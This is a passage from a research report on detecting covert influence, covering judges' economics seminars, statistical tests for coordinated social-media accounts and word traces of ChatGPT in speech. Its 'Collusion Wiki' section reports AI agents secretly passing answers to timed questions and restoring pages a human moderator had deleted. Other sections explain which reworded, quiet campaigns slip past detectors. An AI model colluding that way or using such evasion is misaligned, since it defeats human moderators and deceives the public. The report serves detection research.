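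The results also depend on the comparison group. When judges who never attended are included, the effect on language disappears, while the effect on agency votes falls to 10 points but remains statistically significant. Ash and colleagues reply that those judges were learning economics elsewhere, in law school or from their clerks. Antonin Scalia, for example, never took the course but used economic reasoning in a well-known ruling on car safety. This defence is reasonable, but the language result still depends on accepting their choice of comparison group. Both results also disappear if busy courts and years are given more weight, instead of each judge counting equally in each year.

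Cao's *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (2020) applied a similar design to district judges and found no significant effect of the course on economic language, though the data were too limited to rule one out. Judges who had attended law schools with many law-and-economics professors did use more economic language. Ash and colleagues later found an effect of the course in district opinions using their own measure.

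It is also unclear whether the ideas spread to colleagues. In an earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) reported that judges who had only sat on a panel with an attendee began to write more like economists. In the final version, they found little sign of this.

The effect on agency votes is the best supported of the circuit-court findings, since it remains after the change of comparison group. None of the findings shows whether the rulings got better or worse. A September 2025 article on the economics website Econlib cites the study approvingly as evidence that judges learned something useful, and Ash and colleagues cite research in which judges with such training had fewer antitrust decisions appealed. Some judges said at the time that the course had affected them. One appeals judge, quoted in the centre's 1982 annual report, felt that it had made them better able to decide an issue in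 half of their recent cases.

### What an observer could have known in 1986

An analyst with the right records could probably have detected the effect ten years after the first class. When Ash and colleagues restrict the data to 1986 and earlier, votes against the agencies rise by 17 points (standard error 6.5) and economic language rises by 0.47 standard deviations (standard error 0.16). Both results are statistically significant. However, the researchers' comparison group included judges who attended after 1986, and an analyst at the time could not have known who they would be. Word embeddings did not exist then either, though assistants could have scored opinions by hand.

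The main difficulty would have been getting the attendance dates. Newspapers had reported the funding, but no full list of attendees came out until Butler's article in 1999, and that list didn't give the years. Ash and colleagues pieced the years together from annual reports obtained through public-records requests and from the centre. According to The Intercept (2018), they then matched the attendance records to hundreds of thousands of cases.

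Such records are still patchy. In 2007 the judiciary began requiring public disclosure of privately funded seminars, but the Center for Public Integrity, a group of investigative journalists, found that filings from 2008 to 2012 were often incomplete or missing. It still identified 109 seminars and their main sponsors, including the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation and ExxonMobil. NPR (2024) found that dozens of judges had not fully disclosed their trips. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) reports that nearly 60 judges attended, a figure its reporters established through Virginia's freedom of information law. That law covers George Mason because it is a public university, and a private host could have refused the request.

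Judges' written language might give an earlier warning than their votes. Every opinion can be scored for language, while only some cases involve a labour or environmental agency, and a judge may adopt a new way of reasoning before hearing a case in which it changes the outcome. The study does not establish that order, because language and votes both changed soon after the course. The results do suggest checking language early, because the effect on it was largest before 1987 and on courts where few judges had attended. Averaged over whole careers, the effect on language disappears but the effect on votes remains. By the 1990s, economic language was also common among judges who had never attended the Florida course, so it no longer distinguished those who had.

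The timing of each judge's change helps to rule out other explanations. Courts can become more conservative because presidents appoint conservative judges, just as public opinion can change through cohort replacement. But new appointments cannot explain why judges already on the bench change in different years, each soon after attending a seminar. Party loyalty is also a poor explanation if both parties' appointees become more conservative. In a radio interview carried by LAist, Naidu said that the preliminary effects were strongest among judges appointed by Democrats.

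A course with a smaller effect would have gone undetected. To detect a 5-point effect on agency votes with 80 per cent power, the standard error would have to fall from 6.5 points to 1.8. That would take about 13 times the 2,564 votes used in the pre-1987 analysis, or more than 33,000, and the whole dataset contains fewer than 20,000 such votes over 36 years. Researchers cannot enlarge the sample as a pollster could, because they cannot appoint more judges.

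### Legislators, officials and journalists

Manne's centre taught congressional aides in 1975, before it taught any judges. According to the Law & Economics Center's *Henry G. Manne Program in Law & Economics Studies*, staff from Capitol Hill and federal agencies still attend its workshops. Legislators are in some ways easier to study than judges, since they all vote on the same bill on the same day and no random assignment is needed. An analyst with a dated guest list could check whether members who attended began to vote differently from party colleagues who did not. But party leaders press members to vote together, which can hide a change of mind. Aides also write many of the speeches, so new vocabulary may come from a new speechwriter.

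A campaign may also need to persuade only a few swing legislators. Suppose five members attend a seminar, and each casts ten relevant votes before it and ten after. Even with five well-matched colleagues for comparison and every vote independent, an analyst could reliably detect only a change of about 40 percentage points or more. With groups this small, documents and interviews are more likely than statistics to reveal influence.

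The method can work on officials who make regular, measurable decisions. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Azgad-Tromer and Talley, which found that utility regulators set prices closer to standard finance theory after a course in finance. They also cite an experiment in which Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research findings, and the mayors changed their policies. But most officials write unsigned memos, decide in committees and may keep the papers closed for decades, so an analyst often can't tell whose view changed.

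Journalists publish far more signed and dated text than either group, which makes them the best candidates for the language test. But editors choose many of their subjects, and a reporter who moves to the business desk will sound more like an economist without having changed any opinions. Comparing reporters who cover the same event reduces this problem. Funding and attendance are harder to trace, because journalists usually have no legal duty to disclose a paid trip. A reporter who drafts with a chatbot may also pick up words it uses often without adopting the views it expresses. The test also can't analyse stories that journalists decide not to write.

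All three tests are weaker when the influence is private advice, because unlike a seminar, a conversation with a friend, a clerk or a chatbot has no attendance list. Ash and colleagues found that judges who had taken the course were more likely than others to hire clerks from George Mason's law school, so some of the influence may have continued inside their offices. If a judge's clerks consult a chatbot, the company that runs it may have logs, but an outside researcher knows at most when the product came out. District judges also decide many cases without a written opinion, as Cao notes, and *Judge AI* (2026) warns that reported decisions are a selected sample. An operator who privately advised a few judges, and only on cases unlikely to produce a published opinion, would therefore leave researchers almost nothing to measure.

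## Finding coordinated accounts when no message is repeated

Campaigns on social media are easier to study than private advice because they have to post where other people can read them. Investigators can therefore search for the accounts directly, without waiting for opinion to shift. Their main tool is the coordination detector, which flags accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Researchers developed most of these detectors on campaigns that repeated the same text, links or hashtags. Language models can reword every message, which removes much of that repetition.

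Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method and used it to find networks of Twitter accounts in five cases, including the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war. Detectors of this kind work in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that leaves a record, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag or posting at a particular time.
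2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is in that behaviour, and link the pairs that match more closely than chance would allow.
3. Look for dense clusters, in which most accounts are linked to most of the others.

Investigators must also decide how close together in time two actions have to be. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that many detectors count a match only if both actions fall within the same time window. A window of a few seconds picks up automated resharing, while a window of a day also picks up people who read the same newspaper.

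### How much similarity chance allows

The second step needs an estimate of how similar independent accounts would be, which statisticians call a null model. Suppose 100 equally popular articles about Country B's meat tax are circulating. Two accounts each share ten of them, and five are the same. If each account had picked its ten at random, they would have had one in common on average (10 × 10 / 100). The chance of five or more is about 1 in 1,500, so the match looks suspicious.

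If two busier accounts share 50 articles each and have 25 in common, half of each account's links match, as before, but 25 is the number expected by chance (50 × 50 / 100). The expected overlap also depends on how popular the articles are. If five of the 100 articles were front-page stories that everyone shared, the two quieter accounts would have at least five in common.

Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 34,000 pairs of independent accounts would by chance match as closely as the quiet pair did. Investigators therefore look for clusters of matching accounts. Chance matches would be scattered across the network, whereas ten accounts run by one operator might match in all 45 of their possible pairs.

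Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, allow for activity and popularity together. They start with a list of every time an account used an item, such as a hashtag or link, with accounts in one column and items in the other. Shuffling the items leaves each account as active and each item as popular as before, but makes it random who used what. (To save computing time, they approximate the shuffling by random sampling.) Many shuffles show how similar two accounts with those levels of activity tend to be by chance. The result is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would make them at least as similar as they really are:

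p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because accounts that active usually have even more similar hashtags.

Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine state-backed campaigns whose accounts the platform had already identified. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best version averaged about 0.75 but ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one. About half of the nearly 10,000 campaign accounts had too little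 activity for the method to score them.

The shuffling also doesn't account for people's interests. Two butchers who have never met may both share every article against the meat tax, and their agreement would look suspicious under this null model. A comparison group helps here, as it did with Fox News. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that thirteen states' covert operations on Twitter had interacted strategically with each other. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) checked this claim against ordinary users who had discussed the same topics over the same period, and found no significant coordination between any pair of states. For example, accounts run by Qatar had seemed linked to those run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but their retweets of each other were no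 more suspicious than those of ordinary users (p = 0.49).

### The Collusion Wiki

A badly built null model can also make any data look like strong evidence of coordination. In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of AI agents had turned a small German wiki into a message board. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models doing web research, posted about 18,000 times in six weeks. They passed each other answers to timed questions while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages by hand. They left a public log of agents that had clearly cooperated, although they were not trying to change public opinion.

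Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried to measure the cooperation. The test counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, and compared that count with what randomly shuffling the agents' names would produce. But the code had thrown out every pair made by a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. The resulting p-value of 0.0004998 looked like strong evidence of coordination only because of this filtering.

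For example, a page with four edits, by agents A, A, B and C, has six pairs of edits. Excluding the pair made up of A's two edits leaves five, all from different agents. Shuffling the names usually puts the two As on one of those five pairs, which lowers the count of pairs from different agents to four, and no shuffle can raise it above five. With more than two million pairs, practically every shuffle gives a lower count than the real data, so the p-value is the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow, which is 1/2,001, or 0.0004998.

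Murtuza then rebuilt the test to choose pairs without using the names, and to leave out the least active agents and a few general pages, such as the front page, that almost every agent edited. Different agents had made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (89 per cent), significantly fewer than the shuffles produced (p = 0.001), which reversed the earlier result. Agents tended to edit the same page several times in a row, and in the overall count this habit outweighed any cooperation.

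The remaining evidence of cooperation came mostly from what the agents wrote. About 32 per cent of 13,692 edits contained words associated with passing on answers, such as "relay" and "confirmed", and a check of 132 of these edits found no obvious mistakes. In the log, 53 different agents also restored pages that the moderator had deleted. A timing test would therefore have missed a group of agents that were openly working together. A hidden campaign would be harder to catch by reading, because its accounts would not discuss their cooperation in public.

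### TeleTwin: test campaigns with known members

Researchers can measure how often a detector is right only if they know which accounts belong to a campaign, and on real platforms they seldom do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. The messages were mainly in English and Russian, and about a fifth concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran.

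A typical test campaign had ten channels. For each one, a language model imitated the style of a real channel and wrote ten ordinary posts a day about the news and four that promoted a fictional claim, such as that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied the wording, timing, language, links and number of channels to make 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times. None of the posts appeared on Telegram.

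They tried five detectors. One looked for identical text, one for shared links, one for posts made at the same moments, and one for similar wording. The fifth used embeddings to compare meaning, as Ash and colleagues did for judges' opinions, so it could match a sentence with its paraphrase or translation. The table gives the AUC for campaigns of ten channels.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
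|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted hours apart | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, hours apart, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian and half in English, hours apart | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Quiet: one vague claim a day, reworded | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
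| Quiet: one vague claim a day, in each channel's own voice | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The text, link and timing detectors each worked only on campaigns that left the kind of trace that detector measures. Some of their scores are below 0.5, which means real channels looked more coordinated than the campaign. The detector based on meaning ranked the campaign at or very near the top in every test with four campaign posts a day, whatever the language, timing or number of channels.

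It did much worse on the quiet campaigns. An AUC of 0.87 means that an average campaign channel ranked below about 25 of the 195 real ones. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found about one campaign channel in the reworded version and usually none in the second. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels in the second version, the analyst would also have had to flag about 32 real channels, or 17 per cent of them.

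These false alarms fell unevenly across political perspectives. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29 per cent of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran. The rate was 16 per cent for pro-Russian channels and 2 per cent for Palestinian and Arab ones, and it flagged no Israeli channels. The detector based on wording had a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels (five of eight) and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates are uncertain. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the channels most at risk were those that relayed the same agencies or echoed each other.

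Each test covered two weeks. A campaign lasting years would produce far more posts to compare, which might distinguish it from channels that were similar for two weeks by chance. More posts would probably not help tell it apart from real outlets that rewrite the same news agency's reports every day.

### Why results inside the simulation misled

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built the simulated Telegram that gives *TeleTwin* its name. A language model plays 100 of the real channels, using each one's description, past posts and habits, while real messages from 20 official and state-media channels supply the news. The simulation followed events fairly well over three months, when its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But it reacted too weakly to shocks. On the first day of the June war, posts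 about the conflict roughly doubled in the simulation but rose more than tenfold in reality.

When the researchers ran campaigns inside the simulation, every detector failed. The detector based on meaning had ranked a reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but here its AUC was about 0.6. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. One reason was that the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted the campaign. A much bigger reason was that the same model wrote for all the simulated channels. This made the whole platform look like one campaign, because the channels resembled each other about 40 times as strongly, by the detector's measure, as the real ones did.

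A researcher who had tested only in the simulation would have concluded that comparing meaning does not work, even on loud campaigns. That conclusion may become more accurate if more people write their posts with the same few language models, because real channels will then also sound more alike and a campaign will be harder to pick out.

In the simulation, the detector also flagged some ordinary channels that had seen the campaign's claims and restated them in their own words. In each run of the reworded campaign that had an audience, these made up 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels flagged. This kind of false alarm could easily occur on real platforms, where a detector could mistake people persuaded by a campaign for its members.

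### What investigators find today

Many real campaigns are still easier to detect than the harder test cases. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts that relied on copied text and concentrated resharing. Such campaigns may be overrepresented among the known ones, though, because they are the easiest to detect.

AI-run influence campaigns have begun to appear. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into thousands of fake accounts run by AI agents. American intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. One of the firms, IntelEye, denies running influence campaigns and says its roughly 1,000 working accounts are for defensive research. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious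 AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still see no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

Signs of AI writing can also help identify coordinated accounts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) first estimates which messages a language model wrote, then looks for concentrations of them among particular users, topics and periods. In posts about the 2024 American presidential election, this method detected growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. But people also use AI to write sincere posts, so AI authorship does not prove that a campaign exists. A campaign may also leave no written orders for investigators to find. In the simulations in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), AI agents that were merely told which others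 shared their goal coordinated almost as strongly as agents that met to vote on a strategy.

### Finding a campaign and finding its effect

Even a perfect detector would not reveal whether a campaign had changed anyone's mind. During the 2016 American presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which is closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. About 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its posts in the eight months before the vote, according to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023).

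Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Twitter users whom YouGov surveyed in April 2016, just before the election, and again afterwards to ask how they had voted. They collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the campaign's posts. Most exposure to these posts came through retweets by ordinary users.

Exposure was also very concentrated, with one per cent of the respondents accounting for 70 per cent of it. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

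The same people answered each time, so Eady and colleagues could check whether those with more exposure had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in their ideology or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. They estimated that exposure had changed Trump's support by −0.18 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

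That interval rules out a large effect more convincingly than a slow one. Between April and the election, a campaign at Country B's speed would have added about 1.2 points, which is above the upper limit, but one adding 0.1 points a month would have added 0.7 points and could have gone unnoticed. The limits on attitudes were looser. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly ten points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

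The study has other limits. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and people choose whom to follow, so Eady and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect. They knew which posts could have appeared in a feed but not which ones anyone read. They did not study other platforms or the hacking of political opponents, and they could not count accounts that Twitter had missed. The campaign also mostly reached people who already agreed with it, so the result is weak evidence about a campaign that reaches undecided people for years. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that its campaign had worked, because that belief damaged trust in elections.

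Their answer came more than six years after the vote, and only because researchers had recruited a panel before anyone had a list of the Russian accounts. Measuring how far a campaign's posts spread is quicker. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election. State-backed campaigns elsewhere varied widely in influence. In a model of resharing, several were as well placed to spread a message as the network's best-connected accounts. But people can share a post without believing it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

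### Continuous monitoring and false accusations

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) recommends "always-on detection with public audits" as the first line of defence. The AI swarms it describes have lasting memories, vary their tone, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Platforms would continuously scan live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, and outsiders would check how they did it. The detectors would judge how accounts behave, not whether their posts are true, so no official would have to decide what is true.

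The article favours legal requirements over voluntary promises because platforms earn money from engagement figures that fake accounts inflate. Companies would have to disclose promptly when they flagged an account for coordinated behaviour, with a process for correcting mistakes. A network of universities, charities and international bodies, called an "AI Influence Observatory", would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

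This kind of monitoring could be much faster than polling. *TeleTwin*'s detectors needed two weeks of posts to find the loud campaigns, whereas monthly measurements of opinion would take about 35 months on average to raise an alarm in Country B. But such a monitor could miss a lot, as the quiet campaigns show. Schroeder and colleagues also want researchers to test detectors against simulated swarms. The failure inside *TeleTwin* suggests that researchers should first check that the simulated public is as varied as the real one.

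The article warns that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from "genuine, often bursty human grassroots coordination". Attackers might train swarms to resemble real movements, and people might discredit their opponents by falsely calling them bots. The article also warns that governments could enforce badly designed rules selectively.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. Suppose a platform has ten million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to hidden campaigns. Suppose also that a detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of the rest, which is the highest rate in *TeleTwin* for loud campaigns. It would flag 8,000 campaign accounts and about 30,000 real people, so almost four in five of its flags would be wrong.

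Real activists are especially likely to be flagged as coordinated, because organising means getting people to act together. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes activists as typically coordinated but authentic, and notes that nobody had yet managed to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination automatically. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a group of accounts in the same election that was so tightly coordinated that earlier methods would have flagged it as malicious, though its members were protesting activists. Sudden news can also make people who aren't organised look coordinated. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that detectors raised false alarms when many people reacted online to the same event.

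A false accusation can do harm that a later correction does not undo. If a platform suspends a genuine movement's accounts in the week of a parliamentary vote, the movement loses its chance to influence that vote, and politicians who want to avoid its arguments can dismiss its supporters as fake. Suspicion could also spread to other groups that hold the same view.

An accusation of coordination can mislead even when the fake accounts exist. In August 2026 the social media company X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted against AI and data centres, amplifying posts by real Americans. Removing the bots was reasonable, but their existence did not make the Americans' objections less sincere. Antonakaki and Ioannidis want a person to review a detector's output before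 anyone acts on it. They also want the detector's error rates published separately for each political community.

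## The spread of "delve": a trace of AI in human speech

Coordination detectors look for the accounts that send messages, but investigators can also look for traces of a source in how its audience talks. The clearest trace of AI so far is the word "delve". Early versions of ChatGPT used it far more than people did, and within about eighteen months of the chatbot's release in November 2022, podcasters were saying it more often in unscripted conversation. Nobody is known to have planned this, so it counts as natural change. But it was gradual, it came largely from one company's product, and researchers traced it.

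### Excess words in scientific papers

The change appeared first in writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured it by adapting a method used to estimate the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic. Statisticians had projected from earlier years how many people would normally have died, then subtracted that from the number who did. They didn't need to know what had killed any particular person.

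Kobak and colleagues applied this logic to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The pandemic had also produced a burst of new vocabulary, but almost all of it named things, such as "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "underscore", and two thirds of them were verbs, which a new disease would not explain.

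The gap also gives a minimum for how many texts a language model has edited. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use the word "these" as an example. It appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33 per cent. A model can add the word only to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which is 67 per cent of them:

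minimum share edited = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

Using many marker words and the full text of papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025.

Word counts like these cannot show whether a model put "delve" into a paper or the author had picked up the word and typed it. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the second effect is much smaller and slower.

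### From writing to unscripted speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, because nobody can paste a word into a live conversation. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes, up to April 2026.

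To find the words that GPT models use unusually often, the researchers asked three early GPT models to polish, improve or clarify more than 18,000 scientific abstracts. They then compared each word's odds before and after, meaning the chance that an abstract contains the word divided by the chance that it does not. In one set of abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. "Boast", "meticulous" and "swift" were also among the words with the largest increases.

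Some podcasters read from scripts, which ChatGPT might have written, so Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. To identify scripted speech, they also trained a classifier on 399 episodes that three listeners had rated for hesitations, fillers and self-corrections. It was right about 90 per cent of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain. They then used a language model to check what each target word meant in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift did not count as uses of "swift".

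The baseline came from a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use matched the target word's before ChatGPT's release. This invented example uses two such words. The figures are the percentage of episodes containing each word.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word X | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Word Y | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Mix of 60% X and 40% Y | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
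| Target word | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The mix follows the target exactly until the release. In 2024 it predicts 3.2 per cent, but the target reaches 4.6 per cent, which is 44 per cent higher. The mix serves as a comparison, like the towns without Fox News.

For each real target, Yakura and colleagues chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before the release, and weighted them to give the best match. They left out words that ChatGPT clearly over- or underuses, since its release could have changed those too. They also left out the 20 words closest in meaning to the target. If people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and a baseline containing it would exaggerate the rise in "delve".

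The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in the use of "delve" on science and technology podcasts has a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 63 per cent. As a placebo test, the researchers treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the target, and none departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve". The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The rise on education podcasts could be due to chance (p = 0.06), the rise in the general sample was small, and sports podcasters used the word slightly less than expected. The study is therefore better evidence about people who discuss technology than about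 the whole public.

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly fell. The typical word peaked about 50 per cent above its baseline. Yakura and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT might have learned words that were already becoming fashionable. They repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough to leave ChatGPT out of the data, and the average change was close to zero. They could not rule out that ChatGPT had also affected the comparison words, which would make the size of the effect less certain.

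An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23 per cent if the chatbot had used the alternative. Only 15 people noticed the pattern in the chatbot's words. The chatbot's words were chosen at random, so the game must have caused the difference, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

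### The best-known markers fade

The same rise and fall appears in print. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, counted 80 suspected marker words in 1.25 million articles from one publisher. "Delve" appeared in 0.5 per cent of articles in 2021, 4.9 per cent in 2024 and 2.1 per cent in 2025. Thirty of the 80 words became rarer in 2025, but "underscore" kept rising, from 0.8 per cent of articles in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, searched 2.5 million papers without starting from a list of suspected words. They found 796 words that had surged since 2022 and only 71 that had risen and then dropped, so most markers have lasted longer than "delve".

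Publicity may have helped end the fashion for "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) dates the start of its decline in abstracts to the spring of 2024, when researchers publicly identified it as a sign of ChatGPT. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that many more style words rose and then fell in use between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight preceding three-year periods. But the models also changed. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", and in Yakura and colleagues' tests GPT-5 used "delve" less than human authors did. Use of the word in podcasts fell below the baseline, perhaps because podcasters are avoiding a word that sounds like AI or copying newer models that rarely use it.

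### Traces in parliaments

Nobody appears to have measured marker words in legislators' speeches against a proper baseline. PoliticsHome counted uses of "I rise to speak", an opening that one British MP considers typical of ChatGPT. Members of the two houses had used it 601 times so far in 2025, compared with 131 times in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023. But Parliament did not sit for several weeks in the summer of 2024 because of a general election, and the count is not adjusted for the number of speeches. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says more backbench MPs now speak in debates, for less time each. That would increase the number of openings whether or not AI wrote the speeches.

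The evidence on written texts is better. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. When they tested it on texts from 2021, also before ChatGPT, it flagged almost nothing. By 2025–26 it flagged 6.5 per cent of Swedish parliamentary motions, and in early 2026, 2.1 per cent of British written statements. None of the texts disclosed AI use. These rates measure who or what drafted the texts, not whether the politicians' own language has changed.

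*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) counts long dashes without spaces around them, a habit common in AI writing, in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The share of releases containing one rose from about 13 per cent in 2021–2023 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. The share did not jump when ChatGPT came out, and almost the whole increase came in 2025, just after an election. Offices present in the data throughout also used more dashes, but their staff may have changed. Czuma treats the finding as exploratory, partly because the data failed a quality check set in advance.

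### Without the four advantages

Researchers could trace "delve" because they knew when ChatGPT came out and had a distinctive marker and a huge archive from before the release. OpenAI also had no reason to hide the word. Researchers looking for a hidden campaign might have none of these advantages.

An analyst who didn't know ChatGPT's release date would have had to search for when speech began to change. When Yakura and colleagues tried every month as the starting point, the change looked largest from September 2023, ten months after the real release. A campaign that grew slowly would be even harder to date, and an uncertain date leaves room for other explanations, as the congressional dashes show. The analyst would still have some evidence, because the words ChatGPT favoured most would still be the ones whose use had risen most.

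That evidence depends on knowing which words the source favours. When Yakura and colleagues ignored ChatGPT's preferences and ranked 3,535 words by how clearly their use had shifted, "delve" was near the top, along with "python" and "gpu". The steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". From the podcasts alone, the researchers could not have linked "delve" to a chatbot and "python" to a boom in programming. They could tell the difference because they were able to query ChatGPT, and an investigator can do the same only after identifying a suspected source and gaining access to it.

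If the archive had begun in 2024, "delve" would have looked like an old academic word going out of fashion. Investigators could still have compared heavy and light users of chatbots, though less reliably. Archives from before AI are irreplaceable because text written since 2022 is an unknown mixture of human and machine writing. Holzwarth and colleagues note that even an intact archive loses some of its value with time, because trends measured up to 2022 become a weaker guide each year to how people would be writing now without AI.

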